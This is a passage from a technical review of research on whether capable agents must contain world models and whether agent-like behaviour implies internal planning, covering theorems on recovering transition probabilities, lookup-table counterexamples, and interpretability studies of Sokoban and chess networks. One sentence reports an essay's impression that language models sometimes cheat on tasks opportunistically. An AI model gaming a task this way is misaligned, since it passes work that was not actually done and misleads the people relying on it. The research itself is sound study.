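- The environment is communicating, which means that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.
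- The agent observes the state in full.
- The agent is a deterministic goal-conditioned policy. It receives a goal along with the history so far, and the same goal and history always produce the same action.
- A sub-goal is to reach one of a given set of states, or to take a given action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal consists of a sequence of sub-goals, or of several alternative sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
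- For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any policy could have.

For example, a maintenance robot might have the goal of either completing a series of repairs or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. If the best possible policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, the robot must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

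The theorem states that for n above 1, the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

It makes no assumptions about the agent's architecture or training.

### The proof as a series of bets

Suppose P is 0.3 on the flooded road. To recover this number from the agent's policy, we give the agent a goal with two alternatives:

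1. Stay on the first day. Then set out from B 50 times and reach C at most k times.
2. Move on the first day. Then set out from B 50 times and reach C more than k times.

The first action commits the agent to one alternative and does not count as one of the 50 attempts.

The environment is communicating and the goal has no time limit, so the agent can always get back to B for another attempt. The only uncertainty is how often the road will be open. The number of arrivals in 50 attempts has a binomial distribution, which determines the best possible chance of success for each bet.

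| k | Chance of at most k arrivals | Chance of more than k | Bet of an agent with δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.92 | more than 10 |
| 14 | 0.45 | 0.55 | more than 14 |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.43 | at most 15 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.05 | at most 20 |

At k = 14, a bet on "at most 14" would have only 81 per cent of the best possible chance, and δ = 0.1 requires at least 90 per cent. The agent must therefore switch at exactly k = 15, and 15/50 gives an estimate of 0.3. Given this failure rate, someone who did not know P could infer from the switch that it is between about 0.287 and 0.315. We don't have to watch the 50 attempts, because only the first action matters. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function.

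Each attempt has two sub-goals, setting out from B and getting the required outcome, and the first action adds one more, so fifty attempts make a goal of depth 101. For n = 101, P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the theorem's error bound is 0.068. This bound is looser than the range above because the proof uses a general inequality that holds for any failure rate below 1. With 100 attempts, the depth is 201, the switch comes near k = 30 and the bound is 0.048.

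Even an agent that often fails reveals something about P. With 50 attempts and δ = 0.5, the switch can come anywhere from 14 to 16. With δ = 0.9, it can come anywhere from 11 to 19, which gives estimates between 0.22 and 0.38. Deeper goals compensate for a high failure rate. At δ = 0.9, a depth of 901 brings the bound back to 0.068.

The agent need not learn about rare transitions. If P is 0.001, the bound at n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is 0.0047, nearly five times P, so the agent could treat the transition as impossible.

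### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound gives no information at n = 1. Richens and colleagues prove that, at least for goals the agent must achieve on its very next step, even an optimal policy sets no limit on any single transition probability, so no other method could do better. An agent can be optimal for all such goals if it knows which action is most likely to lead to each set of target states. If two buttons are equally likely to light a lamp, for example, always pressing the left one is optimal whether the lamp lights 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent.

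### Recovering models from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of data, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The table gives the average error of the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
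|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The agents did not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because each failed completely at some goals. The procedure still worked well for agents whose average regret was low.

Deeper goals helped more when the agents had more experience. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times. If a transition has a probability of 0.2, its frequency in 100 tries differs from 0.2 by about 0.03 on average. Most of the remaining error therefore probably came from what the agents had learned rather than from the procedure.

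The agents planned with an explicit learned model, which the procedure could not access. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model an agent is known to have, but it does not test whether a network trained without an explicit model develops one.

### Random choices, simpler goals and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can randomise their choices. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing. Below this limit, the agent must choose the better bet more often when the difference is large enough, so we can look for the k at which its more frequent choice changes. With P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, the error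 bound rises from 0.068 to 0.113.

Cifuentes also simplified the goals. Arrivals and failures can come in any order, so "at most 15 arrivals in 50 attempts" covers nearly four trillion sequences. Each new goal allows only two, such as one arrival or several failures in a row. If P is 0.3, an optimal agent prefers three failures in a row (a chance of 0.343) to one arrival, but prefers one arrival to four failures in a row (0.240). These two choices alone place P between 0.276 and 0.318.

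With these goals, the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound. For example, comparing ten successes in a row with 33 and then 34 failures in a row places P between 0.299 and 0.303. But even the best policy would achieve either of these goals less than once in 100,000 tries. Almost every attempt fails whichever bet the agent makes, so the simpler goals make its competence harder to check.

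Another extension, which Cifuentes calls somewhat counterintuitive, covers hidden states, such as when a courier cannot tell the depots apart. The goal still refers to the true depots, and a courier who acts at random will eventually set out from B 50 times without knowing it. The best chance of success is the same as before, so the first action still reveals P. Cifuentes notes that an agent in this setting can achieve a goal without realising it, and needs knowledge only for the first bet.

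If the goals instead referred to what the agent observes, and all states looked the same, an optimal agent would not need to know any transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly.

### Average performance

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the requirement to do well on every goal with a limit on average regret over many bets. Suppose one side of a bet wins with probability 0.75, and the agent chooses the other side 10 per cent of the time. It wins 70 per cent of the time when 75 was possible, so its relative regret is 6.7 per cent. In general, the relative regret on a bet is

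w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

where w is the probability of choosing the wrong side, and m is the distance between the chance of winning and one half. An agent with low average regret must therefore usually choose the right side when the odds are clear. Nayebi uses this to bound the average error of the recovered transition probabilities.

However, a recovered model can have a low average error and still contain no information about which states can follow which. Nayebi's theorem gives every combination of state, action and next state equal weight. In a world with 1,000 states where each action has at most five possible outcomes, at least 99.5 per cent of these combinations never happen. An agent that always bets on "at most k" then has an average regret of at most 0.005. The model recovered from this agent sets every transition probability to zero, and its average error is only 0.001.

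### When memory is necessary

For hidden states, Nayebi uses tests in which the agent bets yes or no on whether a certain observation will follow a specified series of actions. Even perfect bets do not reveal the probabilities, because "yes" is the best bet whether the chance is 60 or 90 per cent. We can recover the probabilities if the agent also chooses between each test and lotteries with known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.05.

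The same approach shows when an agent needs memory. In the corridor problem from the start of this report, suppose the agent's memory at the junction is the same whichever way the sign pointed. The agent must then bet the same way in both cases on whether a left turn will earn the reward, so its average regret across the two cases is one half.

The argument also holds when test outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a test succeeds with probability at least 0.9 after one history and at most 0.1 after another. An agent that does not distinguish the two histories has an average regret of at least 0.44 on this test. Low regret therefore requires a memory that separates histories after which the agent should bet confidently in opposite directions, but not histories that the tests never distinguish.

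Nayebi also proves that if two agents have almost no regret on the same tests, and neither memory contains unnecessary distinctions, their memory states match apart from labels. Trained networks may not meet the second condition, and Mikulik and colleagues' networks probably did not.

### Questions that transition probabilities cannot answer

Even perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities leaves some questions about the world open. Suppose a machine has two buttons, each of which lights a lamp half the time. In one version, both buttons work on some turns and neither works on the rest. In another, exactly one button works on each turn. The transition probabilities are the same in both versions, so the same policies are optimal. But if an agent presses the left button and the lamp stays off, the right button would also have failed in the first version, whereas it would have worked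 in the second. Nayebi concludes that optimal behaviour on these goals does not, in general, reveal the answers to such counterfactual questions.

Richens and colleagues also note that if two parts of the state change at the same time, the transition probabilities usually don't reveal which one influences the other. An agent that has to cope with changes to the environment itself does need this causal knowledge, according to an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt. Adapting to new environments therefore requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

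### The information in one optimal policy

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate that an optimal policy for a single reward function contains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about its environment, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. For ten states and four actions, this is 10 × 2 = 20 bits.

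The calculation assumes an observer who at first considers all possible sets of transition probabilities equally likely, and it has four steps:

1. There are mⁿ deterministic policies that respond only to the current state.
2. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an equally likely environment where another policy is optimal. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the environments.
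3. If the reward depends only on the state and is not the same everywhere, the probability that two policies tie for the best is zero.
4. Learning which policy is optimal therefore reduces the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, which is n log₂ m bits.

In the example, the factor is about a million. The result holds for discounted, finite-horizon and average rewards, with a minor condition when the horizon is a single step. It also holds for other priors, as long as they treat all actions alike.

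A policy for a single reward can carry at most 20 bits, because it is a list of ten choices among four actions. An environment of this size has 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 independent transition probabilities, so learning even one yes-or-no fact about each would take up to 360 bits. A goal-conditioned policy can carry far more than 20 bits, because it contains a separate list for each goal.

A policy that maximises only the next reward also carries n log₂ m bits if every state is a possible starting point. This is consistent with the finding that short-sighted agents reveal no limits on transition probabilities, because a policy can show which of two actions is better, and so rule out many combinations of probabilities, without limiting any one of them.

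On this measure, the observer learns 20 bits even if the best policy is to take the same action in every state, because any of the other policies could have been the best one. These bits come from knowing both what the policy is and that it is optimal. A policy chosen at random would be optimal about one time in a million. An observer who was told that it was optimal would learn the same 20 bits, although nothing about the environment had shaped the policy. Harwood and colleagues therefore make no claim about what form an internal model takes.

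### Recoverable information and the agent's own use of it

Richens and colleagues' theorem shows that the policy determines the transition probabilities. They acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the agent uses those probabilities, for example to plan. Even a look-up table with the right action for every goal and history would contain a world model in the sense that its entries determine the probabilities.

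The bets in the proof require only a narrow kind of knowledge. They have no time limit, so after the first action, acting at random works as well as any planned route, even for an agent that can see the state. An agent could therefore do well on every goal the proof uses by placing each bet correctly and then acting at random. We could recover all the transition probabilities from this agent, although it might be unable to find its way efficiently from one state to another.

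Richens and colleagues compare their method with probes of a network's activations, where it can be unclear whether the model is in the network or in the probe. Their method involves no training and is the same for every agent and environment that meets the assumptions. Any information the policy determines must also be present in the activations that produce the policy. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the investigator supplied the model, but it leaves open whether the network stores the information in a form it can use for other decisions.

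The procedure can also miss knowledge that an agent has. An agent that has an accurate model but plans badly may place the wrong bets, and Richens and colleagues accept that a probe might still find the model.

If we assume only that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. But this result assumes that the agent has a model, so it cannot be evidence that competent agents need one.

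### How much competence the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes good performance on every goal up to a given depth, and Cifuentes calculates that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. Richens and colleagues reply that their proof needs only about n simple goals for each transition, and their experiment suggests that good average performance may be enough.

But Harwood and colleagues find this class of goals unnatural and prefer ordinary reward maximisation. Few people ask an agent to bet on how often one particular transition will happen in 50 attempts, and an agent could be good at everyday tasks but bad at such bets. It is also hard to check whether an agent meets the assumption, because the failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible policy, whose chance of success depends on the transition probabilities the procedure is supposed to recover.

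The procedure also becomes impractical in large environments. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and finding the switch by repeated halving takes about six queries for each. A screen of 100 black-or-white pixels has about 10³⁰ states. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable methods to future work.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Model-free methods train a policy or value function without building an explicit model of the environment. The theorem does not rule out these methods, but it implies that any sufficiently general agent they produced would contain a world model. Training a general agent is therefore at least as hard as learning how its environment works, and the researchers expect this to limit what agents can do in environments that are hard to model.

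How much an agent has to learn still depends on its goals. The lift controller described earlier would need to learn how street traffic behaves only if it also had to do well on bets about the traffic. Nayebi similarly argues that a task can force an agent to develop an internal representation only if that representation affects the agent's performance.

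## Whether agent-like behaviour requires planning inside the network

Even a look-up table can contain a world model by the standard of the previous section's theorems, although it never predicts or compares anything. A stronger claim is that a system that acts like an agent must work like one inside.

Researchers call this the agent-structure problem. In a 2019 post on the online forum LessWrong, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, but doubted that anyone could define the terms so that the claim was both true and useful. In 2022 John Wentworth described the theorem needed for a positive answer, which would show that a system that reliably steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, asks under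 what conditions the behaviour implies the structure.

### Defining behaviour and structure separately

Altair defines agent-like behaviour by its effects, because defining it as behaviour that only a planner can produce would make the conjecture true by definition. A system behaves like an agent if its presence moves events from their default course towards a particular outcome, and the more specific that outcome, the more agent-like the behaviour.

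Structure concerns the process inside the system. Altair's working definition has three parts:

- a world model, which starts out ignorant and improves as observations arrive
- a planning module, which proposes actions and uses the model to predict their outcomes
- a representation of values, which picks out the preferred outcome and so the action.

The courier's network with weights 1, 1 and −1 has none of these three parts, but a network that runs value iteration before each choice has at least a simple version of each.

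Wentworth also wants the world model and the search process to be separate subsystems that exchange only limited information with the rest of the system. Some planners might fail this test. Suppose an agent repeatedly imagines a possible world, adjusts its plan slightly to do better there, then forgets that world. After many rounds, the plan suits the agent's beliefs as a whole, but nothing in its memory is a model of the world.

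### The giant look-up table

The main counterexample is a table that lists an action for every sequence of observations. Such a table can copy any agent perfectly without planning, but it can be very large. If an agent receives one of 10 possible observations at each step and acts for 20 steps, the table needs 10 rows for the first step, 100 for the second and 10²⁰ for the twentieth, or about 1.1 × 10²⁰ in total. With four possible actions, each entry takes two bits, so the actions alone fill about 28 million terabytes. Defenders of the conjecture have three answers.

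One way to exclude the lookup table is to limit the length of the policy's description. The table grows exponentially with time, so any reasonable limit excludes it. Real networks already meet such a limit. A network with 100 million 32-bit parameters holds about 70 billion times fewer bits than this table. But a policy can be short without planning. Altair gives the example of mazes without loops, where "keep to the left-hand wall" always leads to the exit. The environments must therefore be varied enough that no such rule works in all of them.

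Another way to distinguish a planner from a lookup table is to require good performance in new environments. A finite table has no rows for observation sequences its maker left out, whereas a planner may work out what to do. This test depends on how the new environments are chosen, because a bigger table can cover any fixed list of them.

Garrabrant answers by looking at where the table came from. Perhaps nobody could fill in such a table without an agent-like process to find the right entries. The conjecture would then be that agent-like structure exists either in the system or somewhere in its causal history. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network fits this version, because it learned from Stockfish's searches. But this version is much less useful to someone inspecting a trained network, since all the planning could have taken place before training ended. It also risks covering almost anything,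 even a digger wasp that repeats a fixed routine, if we count evolution as the search that produced the routine.

### A theorem with undefined terms

Altair combines the limit on length with a demand for performance. The proposed theorem would work as follows:

1. Run every policy in some class in every environment in another class, for a given time.
2. Discard the policies that fall short of ideal performance by more than a given amount.
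3. Discard those whose descriptions exceed a given length.
4. State the minimum degree of agent structure that the remaining policies must have, on a scale where a look-up table scores about zero and an ideal agent scores the maximum.

Ideally, this minimum would approach the maximum as the time grows, the permitted shortfall shrinks and the length limit falls. The limit must stay high enough to allow a real agent, because otherwise it would exclude every policy that performs well. Similarly, Altair measures the shortfall from ideal performance because only finitely many sequences of actions are possible in a fixed time, so a performance threshold that kept rising would eventually eliminate every policy.

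Altair does not yet call this a conjecture because most of its terms are undefined, including the degree of agent structure, the measure of performance, and the classes of policies and environments. The answer might depend on the order in which the quantities approach their limits, or some policies might perform perfectly in the long run with no agent structure.

### Language models as tables of circuits

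The March 2026 essay *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* suggests that language models may already be a counterexample to the idea that agent-like behaviour requires planning inside the network. The models of early 2026 seemed capable without any obvious agent structure, whereas in 2019 the essay's author would have expected systems this capable to pursue their goals ruthlessly.

The essay's explanation is that a language model stores an enormous number of short computations, called circuits, which share units. A quick parallel process selects which circuits to run. The number of layers limits how many steps a circuit can take, but one circuit's output can be another's input. The model therefore resembles a table whose entries are small programs instead of actions, which would let it respond sensibly to inputs it has never seen.

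As evidence, the essay reports that models often try one strategy after another and less often use the details of a failed attempt to form a new strategy. When they cheat on a task, the cheating looks opportunistic rather than part of a larger plan. These are the author's impressions, not measurements, and a poor planner might behave the same way.

The essay leaves open how much long written reasoning affects its argument. In the comments, readers object that shallow circuits can be combined into almost any program. They also point out that later layers can draw on internal activations from earlier positions, so a model's memory is not limited to the roughly ten bits in each written token. A long series of passes through the network might therefore amount to planning, even if each pass runs only a shallow circuit.

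*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) proposes a version of the sceptical view in which a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. If so, the rarity of a task should predict a model's failures better than it predicts a person's, which researchers could test using chess with slightly altered rules. Ruoss and colleagues' network plays Chess960 poorly, which fits the prediction, although that network is not a language model. Such a failure does not rule out planning, however, because a planner that has learned only the usual game may also misjudge an unusual one.

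### Planned moves in Sokoban

Since a lookup table can copy any behaviour, direct evidence of planning has to come from inside the network. Finding a representation of future moves is weak evidence on its own, because the moves of an agent that follows a fixed habit are also predictable. The evidence is stronger if changing the representation changes what the agent does, and stronger still if the process that produces the representation works on unfamiliar problems.

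*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network with a grid-shaped memory. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square, and the network updates all the layers three times before each move. The agent learned by model-free reinforcement learning over 250 million steps.

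Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it (or "never") and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it (or "never"). Each probe read only the network's 32 activations for that square and had just 160 parameters. The probes did far better than ones that read the board itself, which suggests that the network, rather than the probes, had computed the information.

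The researchers then tried to change the agent's plan. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, for either the agent or a box. To make the agent avoid the short route, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on that route's squares. They also marked one square to start the agent or the box on the long route. The table shows how often, in per cent, the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they used random directions of similar size instead.

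| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe directions | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The researchers marked the short route again at every step, so part of the effect may come from blocking it continuously. But they marked only one square on the long route, and the agent found the rest of the route itself. In the examples they show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route. This is strong evidence that the represented plan guides the agent's actions.

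Pictures of the decoded plans suggest that the agent forms them by something like bidirectional search, with several paths growing at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Searching from both ends can greatly reduce the number of paths to consider. If every step offers three choices, searching ten steps from one end involves 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths, while searching five steps from each end involves 2 × 3⁵ = 486. In some pictures the agent drops a blocked route for a longer one or assigns a box to a different target, which suggests that it evaluates its plans. The evidence for both the bidirectional search and the evaluation consists of examples rather than measurements.

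Extra time also improves the plans. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, its network performed 15 extra updates, and the decoded plan then predicted the agent's later actions more accurately. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that showing a DRC agent the first position ten times raises its solve rate by 4.7 per cent. They also cite earlier work in which the agent often paused before acting, and its plan changed faster during these pauses.

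*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation for such pauses. Model-free training can favour steps that change only the agent's internal state, because those steps improve the action it finally takes.

Bush and colleagues also saved the network after every million steps of early training. The versions with more accurate decoded plans gained more from extra thinking time. This correlation fits the planning explanation, but both might also rise because the agent is becoming more competent.

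### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues examined the weights of a similar DRC network to find out how it constructs its plans. They sorted its 96 channels, each of which stores one number per square, and found that 59 of them represent future paths. For example, a high value on a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. The network builds a path in four stages:

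1. It activates moves next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Its weights extend these moves square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extend paths also carry these values back along them, which erases moves that lead to a dead end.
4. Where two directions compete on a square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

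To test this account, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps. The solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the 37 other channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the rate by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to make the agent take a different next action by changing its activations. For box movement, changing the channels succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time and using probes succeeded 82.5 per cent. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. They explain that the probes also rely on channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict a network's behaviour well even if some of the channels it relies on don't cause that behaviour.

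The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after the researchers multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4. This suggests that the network had learned a general method for extending paths rather than a list of familiar routes, but the result is a single example and depended on the researchers' adjustment. They also found similar path-extending weights in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

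Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. It has something like each part of Altair's structure. Its weights encode where a move would lead, and its activations act as a rough measure of value. But that measure does not depend on the length of a path, even though each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The network usually picks the shorter path only because shorter paths connect to the target sooner.

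The network only partly matches the definitions. Its plans and values share the same channels, so they are not the separate modules that Wentworth describes. Its knowledge of how boxes move is fixed in the weights, whereas Altair's world model starts with no knowledge and learns from observations.

The DRC design also suits the puzzle unusually well, because its memory is shaped like the board and it updates that memory repeatedly before each move. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a more ordinary network that plays Sokoban and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

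### Look-ahead in chess

Chess networks that play without an external search might still search internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in a 109-million-parameter network from Leela Chess Zero. They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4, which is the third move counting both players' moves.

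Leela has a separate set of activations for each square of the board. The researchers changed each position slightly, in a way that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then used activation patching, which here means copying the activations for one square from Leela's run on the altered position into its run on the original. If this changes Leela's choice, that square's activations held information that Leela was using.

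In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the altered square, had an average effect of 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head (a component that moves information between squares) that often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Cutting this single connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained network.

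Together, these results show that the network represents a later move and uses it to choose the first one. But the puzzles were selected to make look-ahead likely, and the experiments followed only one line of play, so they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which search requires.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied this question using 609 positions in which the network was almost evenly split between two first moves. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. Later consequences of both options therefore affect the choice. Cruz also found traces of the fifth move and weaker ones of the seventh, which is the player's own fourth move.

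Some of Cruz's results fit a conventional search less well. Probes could read the opponent's replies, but patching the squares where those replies landed had no significant direct effect unless one of the player's own moves landed there too. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified responds to certain patterns of landing squares, whether they occur early or late in the line. Cruz could not determine whether the head is a reusable part of a planning process or a sophisticated form of pattern matching.

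### Solutions that the network finds and then rejects

Even if a network looks ahead, it may not act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reads a choice of move from each layer of the same Leela network, leaving out what later layers contribute. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the move read from an intermediate layer was correct but the final output was not. Patching and cutting connections had similar effects in these puzzles to those in solved puzzles, though somewhat smaller.

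The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of these cases, but the network usually chose a quiet move. The researchers suspected that its later layers favour safe play. When they altered the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

Part of the improvement may come from a general preference for aggressive moves rather than from restoring rejected solutions, since puzzles often reward sacrifices. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change also solved 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved before, but it failed 129 that it had previously solved.

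The training objective does not seem to cause these mistakes. When the researchers ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on these positions, it gave the correct move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average. The network can therefore look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move, so a mistake does not show that a network cannot plan.

### Foraging and driving

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for planning in a less structured task. Their agents live on a 96 × 96 grid but see only a 9 × 11 area around them. They have to sleep, avoid predators, and find food and water, and each episode takes place in a new arena. The agents are recurrent networks with 512 units, trained without a world model.

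The agents first explored in widening loops and then returned directly to places where they had found food. They preferred places they had visited recently and places where they had seen more prey, and avoided places where they had met more predators. A linear decoder could predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance.

This is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban experiments provide. The decoder shows that the network's activations contain information about the future, but the researchers did not test whether altering it would change the agent's route. If an agent is heading steadily for a remembered lake, its future position is predictable whether or not it compared routes beforehand.

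The result also depended on an extra training objective, which required the network to report its current position. Without this objective, the decoder did no better than chance. The agents' performance fell in large arenas but not in small ones, so agents may be able to forage well in small arenas without information that the decoder can read. In a later article of the same name, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) write that implicit planning can hardly be distinguished from simpler rules by behaviour alone. They suggest that planning may be a matter of degree.

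*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports experiments that altered driving networks' internal predictions of what nearby vehicles would do. The networks often changed their planned route or speed in response, and correcting a wrong prediction often led to a better plan. A network trained by behaviour cloning adapted reliably when it needed to slow down or change route, but had trouble when it needed to speed up. Predictions influence plans in these networks, as they would in a planner, but the experiments do not show that the networks compare alternative plans.

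### Results that would count against the conjecture

The Sokoban network shows that model-free training can produce planning, but one example cannot show that good performance requires planning. The researchers also chose tasks and networks in which they expected to find planning.

A counterexample would be a compact network that performs almost perfectly in varied, unfamiliar environments where the right first move depends on distant consequences. Researchers would also need to understand the network's mechanism well enough to show that no part of it predicts outcomes or compares alternatives. Failing to decode a plan would not be enough, because the network might store plans in a form that linear probes cannot detect. An account of the weights as detailed as Taufeeque and colleagues' would be much more convincing.

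No network described here meets this standard. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* cites a 2025 finding that neural networks can do arithmetic with collections of heuristics instead of a general method. So a task that seems to call for an algorithm may not need one, but arithmetic does not involve steering an environment. Leela's rejected solutions are not a counterexample either, because the conjecture concerns agent-like behaviour without planning, and in these cases Leela plans but does not behave correctly.

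Researchers could also test Altair's version by training many networks of limited size on increasingly varied Sokoban levels, then measuring how well they perform on new levels and how much they rely on internal plans. If performance kept approaching the optimum while reliance on plans stayed low, the proposed limit would be in doubt.

Even so, Wentworth requires a disproof to work for every set of definitions that plausibly fits the real world, while a proof has to work for only one. Until researchers agree on what counts as a world model and a search process, defenders of the conjecture can answer a counterexample by revising the definitions.
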